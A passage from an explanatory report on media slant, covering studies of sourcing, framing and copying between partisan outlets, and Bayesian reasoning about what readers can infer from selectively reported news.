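4. Place articles that score at least 0.6 in a high-similarity group, those that score 0.3 or less in a low-similarity group, and the rest in between.

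The score for article a is

Sim(a) = max (vₐ · v_b) / (‖vₐ‖ ‖v_b‖)

where vₐ is the vector for its headline, v_b is the vector for a headline from the other outlet, and the maximum is taken over all of that outlet's headlines that day. Two headlines with the same meaning score close to 1. Headlines about an aircraft refit and an ice hockey match scored 0.10.

The researchers checked 100 pairs from the high-similarity group and judged that all of them covered the same event or story. But one of their published examples is doubtful because it matches a Fox headline about a Supreme Court ruling on deportations with a CNN headline about a ruling on dismissed federal employees. Its similarity score is 0.63, so pairs just above the cutoff may share a topic but not an event.

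A language model then marked which sentences made factual claims and what sources they cited. The researchers used these labels to compare several probabilities:

| Probability | Which outlet's was higher |
|---|---|
| A sentence makes a factual claim | CNN |
| A factual claim cites a source | CNN, except in the low-similarity group |
| A cited source has a name | CNN |
| A cited source is an expert, an expert document or an official | CNN |
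| A cited source is another news report or direct evidence, such as a photograph | Fox News |

Fox also used more direct quotations, while CNN paraphrased more and gave more information about its sources' jobs and qualifications. These differences appeared even among closely matched articles, so story selection cannot fully explain them. The mix of news and opinion might explain some of them, because at least one of CNN's published examples is an opinion article, and matching by headline doesn't ensure that both articles are news or both are opinion.

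One of the expert sources most distinctive of Fox was "critics". Writers can use this word to introduce an objection without saying who made it or whether that person knows the subject.

The model that labelled the sentences had an F1 of 73 out of 100, averaged over the categories, so it made many mistakes. In the CNN measles article, for instance, it labelled "a Trump administration official" as a named source. Random mistakes would mostly make the outlets look more alike than they are. But if the model makes more mistakes on one outlet's style, it could create a false difference between outlets. It also treated links to other stories in the Fox measles article as ordinary sentences, which could distort the comparison if Fox uses such links more often.

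The study classed claims as factual without checking whether they were true, so "Employers added 120,000 jobs" would count as factual even if the right number were 20,000. CNN's higher share of factual sentences is therefore not evidence that it was more accurate. The study also didn't separate welcome facts from unwelcome ones, so it cannot show whether either outlet chose weaker sources for facts that hurt its side.

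### Praise and attack on American television

Television presenters can also surround a fact with so much praise or criticism that its meaning seems obvious. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 408,464 episodes from six American stations between January 2013 and March 2025. The researchers split the transcripts into 3.5 million segments of about five minutes each. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, score a sample from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and explain each score. They then trained a smaller model on these scores and used it to score the rest.

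They read GPT-4o's explanations and identified eight recurring features. Six of them describe how a segment treats the parties, namely whether it supports, criticises or blames each one. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. In a simple model, each feature moves the score from a starting point of 50.4:

| Feature | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Supports Republican views | +17.1 |
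| Supports Democratic views | −10.4 |
| Is negative about Democratic views | +8.6 |
| Is negative about Republican views | −8.2 |
| Blames Democrats | +6.8 |
| Blames Republicans | −9.1 |
| Uses inflammatory language | +1.2 |
| Focuses on facts | 0.0 |

Suppose two segments report the same weak jobs figures. One that supports Republican views and both criticises and blames Democrats has a predicted score of 82.9, compared with 50.4 for one with none of these features.

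The eight features explained 73 percent of the variation in scores among segments set aside for testing, compared with 80 percent for a neural network that used the whole transcript. This result is less surprising than it seems, because the features came from GPT-4o's own explanations and GPT-4o labelled both the features and the scores. Supporting Republican views is also close to the definition of a conservative segment. When Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction based on human labels, all six features about the parties remained significant and kept the same direction.

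The three cable stations differed considerably:

| | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that clearly favoured the station's side | Over 90% | About 55% | About 30% |
| Segments that supported its side's views | 70% | 39% | 23% |
| Segments negative about the other side's views | 62% | 53% | 35% |
| Segments with inflammatory language | 34% | 18% | 10% |
| Segments focused on facts | 17% | 33% | 49% |

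Fox supported its own side more often than it criticised the other, while MSNBC and CNN did the reverse. Fox also combined support and criticism more consistently. Dutta and colleagues call this pattern about three times stronger on Fox than on MSNBC, based on odds ratios of 12.6 and 4.2, but odds ratios can make a difference seem larger than it is. If these ratios hold at the stations' average rates, about 79 percent of Fox segments that supported Republican views also criticised Democratic ones, and about 73 percent of MSNBC segments that supported Democratic views also criticised Republican ones. The difference was larger among segments that did not support the station's side, of which about 22 percent on Fox and 39 percent on MSNBC criticised the other side.

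Individual programmes varied widely. On Fox, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report* 68.1. On MSNBC, *Morning Joe* averaged 40.0 and *The Rachel Maddow Show* 30.5. *Special Report*, Fox's comparatively moderate news programme, was therefore about as far from 50 as *The Rachel Maddow Show*, one of MSNBC's best-known opinion programmes. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed very close to 50, partly because they spent about three-quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport.

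Slant also changed over time. After Trump's election in 2016, MSNBC and CNN moved left and Fox moved right. MSNBC and CNN became more moderate when Biden took office, but Fox did not. In early 2020, as Covid-19 began to spread, all three became more neutral and focused more on facts, but they had returned to their usual patterns by the middle of the year. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the stations briefly put information ahead of politics. The subject may also have contributed, since healthcare was among the less partisan topics throughout the period.

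To check the scores, three trained research assistants rated 250 segments. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with GPT-4o's. Average agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 between GPT-4o and a human rater and 0.88 between two human raters. The eight features were harder to identify, with F1 scores between 71 and 85. Because GPT-4o and the assistants might share a liberal bias, the researchers also tested models from Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek on a random sample of the data. The models placed the stations at somewhat different points on the scale, but the main differences between stations remained.

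These checks support the measurements of tone but, like the article ratings that Budak and colleagues collected, they say little about omissions.

### Conflict in Indian election headlines

Not every kind of framing follows an outlet's politics. Chebrolu and colleagues studied conflict frames, which present a story as a fight between opposing sides. They used a classifier trained on 860 hand-labelled headlines to identify these frames in 69,400 headlines from the websites of seven English-language Indian outlets during the 2014 and 2019 general elections.

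One study found no significant link between an outlet's political leaning and how often it used conflict frames. But the odds that a headline used a conflict frame were about twice as high at outlets linked to television channels as at those linked to newspapers.

With only seven outlets, the study could easily have missed a real political difference. In the simpler of the two analyses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds at left-leaning outlets runs from about half to about 1.3 times the odds at right-leaning ones. Once the researchers accounted for television and print, the interval was about 0.8 to 1.5 times. The result is good evidence against a very large difference but not against a moderate one.

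Most outlets were also about equally likely to show either main coalition as the attacker. In 2019, though, three outlets more often showed their own side attacking. Zee News, which leans right, showed Modi's coalition as the attacker in 39 percent of conflict headlines and the rival coalition in 31 percent.

Even at Republic World, a pro-government outlet, more than 40 percent of conflict headlines showed Modi's coalition under attack. Chebrolu and colleagues suggest that such headlines may anger the coalition's supporters and attract readers. Or opposition parties may really have been attacking the coalition more often, since it had become the stronger one. Either way, the outlet published a great deal of criticism of the government, much of it attributed to its opponents.

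Articles were less likely to report the policy in campaign speeches than the criticism. The researchers matched 145 speeches to 607 articles about them. When a speech mentioned the opposing party, 88 percent of the matching articles did too, but only about 30 percent repeated a mention of farmers' problems.

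## How facts pass between rival outlets and get reused

Partisan outlets take many of their facts from organisations that do not share their politics. They publish wire copy, cite or link to mainstream reports, and quote opponents to rebut them. In each case the outlet prints facts that someone else selected, although its editors still choose the stories and the headlines.

### Wire copy

In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford agreed to testify to the Senate about her accusation that Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her. The news agency Reuters reported her decision, and Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, traced the text of the Reuters report through other outlets. The conservative channel OANN copied the whole report. Seven others used parts of it, including the left-leaning Mother Jones and Politicus USA, the public broadcaster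 NPR, and The Russophile, a site that also republishes articles from the Russian state agency Tass.

Horne and colleagues collected 713,000 articles from 194 outlets between February and November 2018. The outlets were a mixture of mainstream and "alternative" ones, meaning those that present themselves as a corrective to the mainstream. To find whole copies, the researchers looked for pairs of articles with almost the same mix of distinctive words. To find partial copies, they used a method from plagiarism detection:

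1. Turn every run of ten characters in an article into a number.
2. Slide a window along these numbers and keep the smallest one at each position. A long enough passage will then leave the same numbers behind in any article that contains it.
3. Find articles that share these numbers, and mark where the matching text starts and ends.
4. Count a partial copy if the matching passages are each longer than 170 characters and add up to at least 350, or about 60 words.

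A program then sorted the outlets into five groups according to who copied whole articles from whom. Partisan outlets on both sides relied on agencies. The left-leaning Talking Points Memo ranked first for copying from other members in the group whose main supplier was the Associated Press, and the right-leaning OANN ranked first in the group that relied on Reuters. These rankings don't measure what share of either site's output came from agencies.

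About 78 percent of matches were between outlets in the same group, though the program forms its groups to make this share high. Partisan sites shared more text with outlets in other groups. Such matches made up 73 percent of the total for a group of 17 mainly left-wing blogs and 71 percent for a group of 33 mostly right-wing sites.

The figure for right-wing sites overstates how much they took from the mainstream. Of the 2,477 articles that passed from the American mainstream group to the right-wing group, 2,038 went to the Drudge Report and 160 to the Western Journal. Drudge is mostly a page of links, so the program may have recorded the linked articles as Drudge's own. Most of the other 279 were speeches by Donald Trump or reports of his remarks, which few of these sites would have been reluctant to publish.

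### New headlines on copied articles

An outlet that copies an article can still change how readers approach it by giving it a new headline. Horne and Adalı (2018), in *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, compared about 54,000 articles that 92 outlets published between April and July 2017. Outlets gave a noticeably different headline to 59 percent of the articles they copied.

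| Original headline | Headline on the copy |
|---|---|
| AP: "Absences, fitness, atmosphere: new ways to track schools" | PBS: "Beyond test scores, here are new ways states are tracking school success" |
| NPR: "Republicans Now Control Obamacare. Will Your Coverage Change?" | Salon: "Death by 1000 cuts: How Republicans can still alter your health coverage" |
| USA Today: "Trey Gowdy, new Oversight Committee chair, plans to deemphasize Russia investigation" | Freedom Daily: "BREAKING: Trey Gowdy Exposes Massive Scam By Hillary And Obama" |

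PBS, the left-leaning Salon and the right-wing Freedom Daily each changed an article's headline but left the text nearly identical to the original. PBS made the headline clearer, Salon turned a question into a warning about Republicans, and Freedom Daily replaced the news with an accusation.

Mainstream outlets such as CBS News and PBS mostly changed punctuation. Several right-wing sites, including The Gateway Pundit and RedState, used more negative words and more words from a list of terms associated with bias, such as "corruption" and "propaganda". Salon also used more words from the bias list, but added positive words rather than negative ones. The lists are crude, since "corruption" counts as biased even in a headline about a corruption trial.

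Alternative sites rarely changed the headline when they copied from each other. True Pundit copied more than 160 articles from the conservative Daily Caller, credited it and kept the headlines. Infowars and Veterans Today copied articles from the Russian state channel RT without crediting it, which is one way state-controlled text can enter web corpora under another name.

Horne and Adalı counted only articles that were nearly word-for-word the same, so these copies almost inevitably kept the original figures, names and quotations. If the Sentinel ran an agency report on the jobs figures but cut the half about falling unemployment, their method would probably miss it. The plagiarism method would find the remaining half, but Horne and colleagues did not analyse what the partial copies left out.

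### Citing mainstream reports

Partisan outlets also take single facts from mainstream articles and name or link to the source. Fox News's website, for example, cites other news reports more often than CNN's does. *Between Journalistic and Movement Logic* (Mayerhöffer and Heft, 2021) studied this practice at 20 right-wing alternative sites in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria, Sweden and Denmark. It examined 1,000 randomly chosen articles, which contained more than 4,500 links and quoted or paraphrased sources.

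The researchers distinguished between citing someone to support a fact or give context, as journalists do, and citing someone to attack opponents or promote allies, as political movements do. The sites mostly cite sources as journalists do. They often refer to mainstream media and "only rarely dismiss or re-frame" what those outlets published. Roskilde University's *New Article Out*, a summary of the study, says the sites try to distance themselves from established media but use them in large numbers to give their own articles legitimacy.

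A citation usually preserves less of the original report than a copied article does. The Sentinel might write, "Even the Courier admits that employers added only 20,000 jobs." This keeps the figure and the Courier's name but omits its explanation about interest rates, though a link would lead readers to the full article. By writing "even", the Sentinel also implies that the fact is more credible because it comes from the other side.

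So accurate citations are weak evidence that a site selects its facts fairly. A site could quote mainstream newspapers correctly every day while choosing only articles about crimes by immigrants. The study covers only right-wing sites, so it can't show whether left-wing sites cite mainstream media in the same way.

### Claims that outlets quote in order to rebut them

An outlet that attacks an opponent's claim usually has to tell readers what it is. In November 2018 the Guardian reported that Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign manager, had secretly met the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange in Ecuador's London embassy. Both men denied it. The Guardian relied on anonymous sources and softened its wording several times within five hours. Five weeks later the story was still unverified.

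Right-wing and conspiracy sites rebutted the Guardian's article about Manafort at length. Horne and colleagues list a Gateway Pundit headline saying that Manafort's passport showed no trips to Britain, and another accusing the Guardian of secretly editing the article. Someone who read only these sites would have learned whom the Guardian had accused, of what, and why the report was in doubt. The sites had a good case against the article, though several had published false stories about Ford two months earlier.

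A false rebuttal can still record a true fact. Suppose employers added only 20,000 jobs, and the Courier wrote, "The opposition leader falsely claims that employers added only 20,000 jobs." The article contains the correct number, but a reader would have to check another source to know it was correct. Rebuttals are therefore a good record of what someone said, but a poor guide to whether it was true. They may also give a poor picture of the opponent's case, since the easiest claim to rebut is often the weakest one.

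Open attacks of this kind are less common than the sites' reputation might suggest. In the same 1,000 right-wing articles, about 14 percent of references were to left-wing sources. The sites presented 62 percent of these neutrally, criticised 36 percent and praised 2 percent, so criticism of left-wing sources made up about one in 20 of all references. This count includes only explicit criticism where the article introduced the source, so it misses rebuttals that present contrary facts without openly criticising the source. Articles dominated by right-wing sources often cited no others, so a reader would often need a different article to find the opposing claim.

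### Accurate reports in support of misleading stories

Facts also pass the other way, when people use accurate mainstream reports to support misleading claims. In November 2022 the Washington Post published an article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true, but mainly because most Americans had been vaccinated. Suppose 80 percent of a population of one million is vaccinated, and Covid-19 kills 10 in every 100,000 vaccinated people and 30 in every 100,000 unvaccinated people. Then 80 vaccinated people and 60 unvaccinated people will die, even though the vaccinated face a third of the risk. The Post later changed the headline.

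Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, use this article as an illustration. They wanted to know whether people who share false news also favour mainstream articles that fit the same stories. Their data came from a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter users, matched to voter records, between May 2018 and November 2021. They proceeded in four steps:

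1. Take the roughly 420,000 news links that at least 20 people in the panel had shared.
2. Identify articles from sites that regularly publish false content, according to the ratings company NewsGuard. Pair each one with every mainstream article that some of the same people had shared, and score the pair by how far the overlap exceeded what the two articles' popularity would predict.
3. Put mainstream articles with scores in the top 1 percent into a "co-shared" group. Compare them with articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5 percent.
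4. Use a program to extract statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine causes shingles". Count how many also recur in the false-news articles or appear in claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 such statements, compared with 0.58 in other articles. The 0.58 is mostly noise, because the program searched for more than 27,000 statements and would find some in ordinary news. After the researchers controlled for the politics of each article's audience, the odds of containing at least one statement were still about 1.24 times as high for co-shared articles as for the others. The result also held in 16 of 18 tests after they removed direct quotations, so quoted politicians do not explain most of the difference.

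Shared subject matter may explain part of the difference. People who post about vaccines tend to share both false and accurate articles about them, and both will contain statements about vaccines. A match also doesn't mean the article supports the statement, since a reporter may mention it to correct it.

Individual articles show more clearly how people reuse accurate news. Goel and colleagues examined nine co-shared articles from liberal outlets that mentioned vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had headlines that were easy to misread, such as The Hill's "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". Two were old reports about other vaccines, including a 2017 NPR article on polio that people reposted as an argument against Covid-19 vaccines. The other four had no obvious use in a misleading argument.

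They found 11 articles that could support claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Six described real cases or specific allegations, such as a West Virginia postman who pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud. Another was a 2012 New York Times report on faulty postal ballots. Among users who had shared false stories about voter fraud, the most popular of the Washington Post's 99 articles on the subject was a history of a plot against Abraham Lincoln's re-election in 1864.

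Few people seem to have shared such articles to mock them. The researchers checked 100 tweets by people who had shared at least five false-news articles, and only three criticised the trustworthy article they linked to. The average co-shared mainstream article also had more sharers than the average false one, 121 compared with 58.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

These counts do not measure whether accurate but misleading articles changed anyone's mind. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories affected people's intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine, using experiments with 18,725 participants in total. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful.

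The researchers used human ratings and a language-processing program to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that many Facebook users saw in the first three months of 2021. They then weighted each effect by the number of views. In simplified form,

average effect per user = (1/N) × Σ vᵢeᵢ

Here N is the number of users, vᵢ is the number of views of link i, and eᵢ is the predicted change in vaccination intention from seeing it once. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the main numbers. Facebook had about 233 million American users. Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or about 0.04 per user. Posts with false claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 percentage points, which implies an average effect of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published figure of 0.05. For unflagged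 links that cast doubt on vaccines, the average effect was 2.28 points, 46 times the published figure for flagged links.

Flagged links did more harm per view but made up only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article with a headline beginning "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all flagged links combined. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read past the headline.

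The ranking is probably right because the difference in reach is so large, but the 2.28-point estimate is less certain. The experiments measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and a model predicted the effect of about 99 percent of the links. Adding up the views assumes that a fifth alarming headline affects someone as much as the first, which seems unlikely. The researchers estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might otherwise have been vaccinated, but this figure is exploratory and depends on all these steps.

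### Copies and source labels in a corpus

Copying makes agreement between outlets in a corpus look stronger than it is. The Reuters report on Ford appears, whole or in part, in the archives of nine outlets, from OANN to Mother Jones. If Reuters had got a detail wrong, the others could have repeated it. Two outlets copied the Guardian's story about Manafort whole and 15 used parts of it, but nobody had confirmed the original article.

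Comparing headlines would miss many copies because outlets often change the headline. Comparing the text works better but can identify the wrong origin. In 2017 the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer posted some of Trump's speeches almost a day before mainstream outlets did, so in Horne and Adalı's data it looked like a source for those outlets, when the real source was the speech.

Labelling whole outlets as reliable or unreliable does not prevent misuse. A developer who kept only reputable newspapers would keep the Tribune's headline about the doctor and the Post's headline about Covid-19 deaths. The same filter would discard accurate reports on disreputable sites, such as Infowars' copies of PBS and CNBC articles. Keeping headlines attached to their articles would preserve the Tribune's caution about the cause of death. Keeping publication dates would show that NPR's polio story was written before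 Covid-19.

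## What can be inferred from a source known to be slanted

Readers who know that the Courier favours the government can still learn from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, combines the likelihood ratio of a report with what the reader believed beforehand:

P(true | report) / P(false | report) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(report | true) / P(report | false)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the reader has seen the report. The first fraction on the right is the odds before, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If a claim starts at even odds and the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Slant affects this calculation only through the likelihood ratio, so a very slanted outlet can still supply strong evidence on some subjects.

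### Three heads in ten flips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", Yudkowsky writes, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Zack Davis works out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019).

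In the first case, the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed. A coin that favours heads is twice as likely to produce each head, so the odds that the coin favours heads double three times, from even to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 percent.

In the second case, the speaker reports every head and no tails, so the other seven flips must have been tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Three doublings and seven halvings make the odds 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails, so the probability that it favours heads is about 6 percent.

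Both speakers make the same true statements. A listener who knows the speaker's rule will reach the right answer, but one who mistakes the second speaker for the first will be very confident of something that is probably false. Davis adds that if a coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, ten thousand flips will produce about 100 tails, enough for a trusted but selective reporter to make the coin look strongly biased towards tails. He concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because listeners can correct for a filter they know about. By this reasoning, an openly partisan newspaper may mislead its readers less than an equally slanted one with a reputation for neutrality.

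Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. Suppose the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick. He opens door 2 half the time if the money is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of switching. If he opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the odds are even. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

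The contestant needs to consider the host's decision to open the door as well as the empty room behind it. Readers likewise have to ask how likely the Courier was to print a claim, not only what they would infer if they had seen the reported facts themselves.

### Welcome and unwelcome claims

Suppose there is a rumour that a government minister took a bribe, and another that an opposition politician did. The first is unwelcome to the Courier and the second is welcome. The rates below are invented.

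| Claim | Printed if true | Printed if false | Ratio if printed | Ratio if not printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Welcome | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.125 |

The ratio for silence comes from the remaining percentages and is 70/99 for the unwelcome claim and 10/80 for the welcome one. If a reader starts at even odds, a report about the minister raises the probability of a bribe to 97 percent, while a report about the opposition politician raises it to 82 percent. Silence about the minister lowers the probability from 50 percent to only 41 percent, because the Courier often ignores such stories even when they are true. Silence about the opposition politician lowers it to 11 percent, because the Courier would almost certainly have printed a true story that damaged the opposition.

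Heavier filtering does not necessarily make a printed report less credible. If the Courier printed only 3 percent of true unwelcome claims and 0.1 percent of false ones, the ratio for a report would still be 30. The ratio for silence would rise to 0.97, so readers could learn almost nothing from the Courier's silence.

The studies of polls and scandals help estimate how often outlets print true claims, but they are little help in estimating how often outlets print false ones. The result is very sensitive to that second rate. If the Courier printed 5 percent of false unwelcome claims instead of 1 percent, the ratio would fall from 30 to 6.

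Readers can also misjudge whom a claim hurts. If the Courier's owner wants a different minister to lead the party, a story about a bribe may be welcome, and the ratio is then closer to 4.5. An outlet may also print a small concession to gain readers' trust. The concession is probably true, but it should not make readers more confident in the outlet's welcome claims, which have their own error rate.

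A source's slant does not justify ignoring every report from the other side. Yudkowsky points out that people who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually already know their own side's best arguments. They have no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding more facts that support their side, so they should still give weight to the uncomfortable fact. One-sided arguments are more dangerous when the listener has never heard the subject discussed.

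### When two opposed outlets agree

The story about the minister is unwelcome to the Courier and welcome to the Sentinel. If the Sentinel's rates for welcome claims are the same as the Courier's, the combined ratios are:

| | Sentinel prints it | Sentinel does not |
|---|---|---|
| Courier prints it | 135 | 3.8 |
| Courier does not | 3.2 | 0.09 |

The 135 is 30 times 4.5. When only the Courier prints the story, the ratio is low because the Sentinel had strong reasons to run it. The Sentinel's editors may have checked the story and found it false, though they may instead have needed another day to confirm it.

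Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the outlets' decisions are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If the Sentinel copied the Courier's article, its version adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 30. Shared sources cause a milder problem. Suppose half of the Courier's false reports of this kind come from a news agency, and the Sentinel prints all of those reports too. The chance that both outlets print a given false claim then rises from 0.2 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the ratio falls from 135 to 45.

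Courts rely on a similar principle. The prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present the evidence that helps them, so together they should show the court all of it. When there are only two possible answers, Yudkowsky considers this almost as good as having one curious investigator. But many political questions have more than two, and the Courier and the Sentinel may both ignore a fact that embarrasses both main parties.

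### Several outlets on the same side

Comparing outlets that share a slant can also help if they omit different facts. Suppose three pro-government newspapers each print 30 percent of unwelcome facts. If they choose independently, about 66 percent of these facts will appear in at least one of them. If they all choose the same facts, the share stays at 30 percent.

Davis examines this with an imaginary society of two factions, the Blues and the Greens. A third of the facts seem to support the Blues, a third seem to support the Greens, and the rest support neither. The Greens punish members who report more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones. Davis then considers an issue with nine relevant facts, three of each kind, and assumes the public decides better when it spreads its attention more evenly across them. He measures this evenness with entropy, which is highest when every fact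 gets equal attention.

| What people in Green areas report | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All nine facts equally | 3.17 |
| All Green and neutral facts, plus one Blue fact each | 3.03 |
| Only Green and neutral facts | 2.58 |

The middle group does well because its members choose different Blue facts. All three become public, though each appears a third as often as the other facts. If everyone chose the same Blue fact, the public would hear only seven facts and the entropy would be 2.81. In practice, members seem likely to choose the same one, because one fact is often safer to mention than the others. A commenter on the essay suggested that Green newspapers would settle on the Blue facts that threatened them least, or on weak versions of Blue arguments.

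The same reader had hoped to find suppressed facts by looking for stories that only some Green newspapers carried. He gave up because newspapers also differ in which local and minor stories they carry, so the method might wrongly suggest that trivial stories, such as kitten rescues, are what matter most to the Blues. Davis warns that he made up the model's assumptions, and its numbers are useful only for showing why it matters whether outlets omit the same facts.

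### When silence should make readers suspicious

In "Good News and Bad News" (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that an interested party who can stay silent but cannot lie may be unable to hide anything. Suppose that only the Courier knows how many jobs employers added, that readers know it has the figure, and that it wants them to believe the number is high. The possible figures are 0, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000, all equally likely. The argument has four steps:

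1. If the Courier never printed the figure, readers would assume the average, which is 50,000. It would therefore gain by printing any figure of 60,000 or more.
2. Silence would then mean 0, 20,000 or 40,000, which average 20,000. The Courier would gain by printing 40,000.
3. Silence would then mean 0 or 20,000, which average 10,000. The Courier would gain by printing 20,000.
4. Silence can now mean only that employers added no jobs, so readers always learn the figure.

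Economists call this unravelling, and it requires readers to know that the outlet has the information. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016) show in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* that unravelling fails when only the sender knows whether he has information. A firm's manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news.

In the jobs example, suppose there is only an even chance that the Courier has obtained the figure. Readers who see nothing should now expect about 40,000 jobs, because the Courier may not know. The Courier can therefore hide a figure of 0 or 20,000 and leave readers with too favourable an impression, even though they have reasoned correctly. An outlet may also omit a known fact for lack of space, which gives it another innocent explanation for silence.

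People are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one participant could disclose private information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Newspaper readers seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out which facts an editor left out.

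Unravelling works best where everyone expects a particular figure on a particular day. When China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate soon after a record high, people had good reason to suspect the next figure was also bad. For less regular news, rival outlets are a better safeguard. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that readers can get by with less sophistication when parties with sufficiently opposed interests compete.

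### Bounded distrust

How often an outlet prints falsehoods depends on the kind of claim. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Scott Alexander uses this to argue for selective trust. He imagines seeing a Fox News report that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of people running. He is a liberal who doesn't trust Fox, but he would believe the report because inventing a massacre would cause an enormous scandal, whereas slanting a story brings complaints from people who complain about Fox anyway.

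Alexander's equivalent example for conservatives is a Washington Post article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx's ideas and regularly read him. The evidence for the second claim was that Marx wrote for a newspaper that Lincoln read. Few people checked the article, but every major American institution scrutinised the 2020 election, so a conservative who distrusts the Post can still believe its report that nobody rigged the result.

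Alexander also argues that people can learn from what a biased source avoids stating. He believes that academics obstruct research linking immigrants in Sweden to crime, but he has not seen experts there flatly deny the link. He therefore gives weight to the direct statement climate scientists have signed that humans are causing global warming. This argument works only if experts would refuse to sign a false statement, and he acknowledges that his confidence about this could be mistaken.

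Sometimes the literal meaning of a statement matters less than when a source tends to use it. In Alexander's joking example, Soviet citizens who heard that the harvest was "good" rather than "glorious" expected to starve. Suppose a government calls the harvest "good" in 5 of every 100 years with enough food and in 60 of every 100 years of famine. The word is then evidence of famine, because the government is 12 times as likely to use it in a famine year as in a year with enough food.

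The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of this in his reply, *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), but he thinks Alexander's rules describe the American media of 1995 better than those of 2022. He argues that breaking the rules now has milder consequences and that the limits keep changing. He says he does not know exactly where they are, and that people who feel sure about them often disagree.

He would still believe Fox about the shooting, even without the footage, because the report makes a specific claim that others could quickly check, Fox is not in the habit of inventing such events, and the story does not suit its politics. If CNN or MSNBC reported the shooting without footage, he would put the probability that the report was true at about 95 percent, because he thinks those channels like to describe incidents as mass shootings.

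Mowshowitz also warns that a source may sacrifice its reputation for one lie that is valuable enough, which he calls its "One Time". An outlet's record on ordinary days may be a poor guide when the stakes are unusually high. Even without lying, rival outlets could leave readers with very different impressions. Mowshowitz imagines police arresting a white man named Abdullah Abdul who was born in Saudi Arabia, and predicts that Fox and MSNBC would report completely different facts about him.

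The two writers mostly disagree about how stable the limits are, and neither systematically counts false reports. The Dominion case supports part of each argument, because Fox crossed its earlier limits after the 2020 election, but doing so was very expensive. A reader who applied one error rate to everything on Fox would have been too suspicious of its decision desk's Arizona projection or too trusting of some of its hosts.

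### How readers respond to newspaper endorsements

An endorsement is an opinion rather than a fact, but it provides a good test of whether people adjust for slant. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, a working paper published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2011, assumed that newspapers know more than voters about how competent each candidate is. A left-leaning newspaper will endorse a Democrat on weaker evidence than a right-leaning one would need. In their model, the credibility of an endorsement for the Democrat is

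φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

Here p is how strong the evidence for the Democrat must be before the newspaper endorses him. The probability that it does so is 1 − Φ(p), and φ(p) is the height of the bell curve at p. An endorsement is more credible the less likely it was beforehand.

The researchers estimated these probabilities from each newspaper's ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. They gave the New York Times a 90 percent chance of endorsing the Democrat Al Gore in 2000. According to Brown University's summary of the published version, the Denver Post's chance was 35 percent. By the formula, the Times's endorsement of Gore has a credibility of about 0.2 and the Post's about 1.1.

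Knight and Chiang tested the model with surveys of 32,014 people taken before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. About 12 percent answered after their newspaper had published its endorsement. The researchers compared these people's voting intentions with those of similar readers who had answered earlier.

| Endorsement in 2000 | Estimated share of readers who switched to the endorsed candidate |
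|---|---|
| Denver Post for Gore | About 3% |
| Chicago Sun-Times for George W. Bush | About 3% |
| New York Times for Gore | Under 1% |
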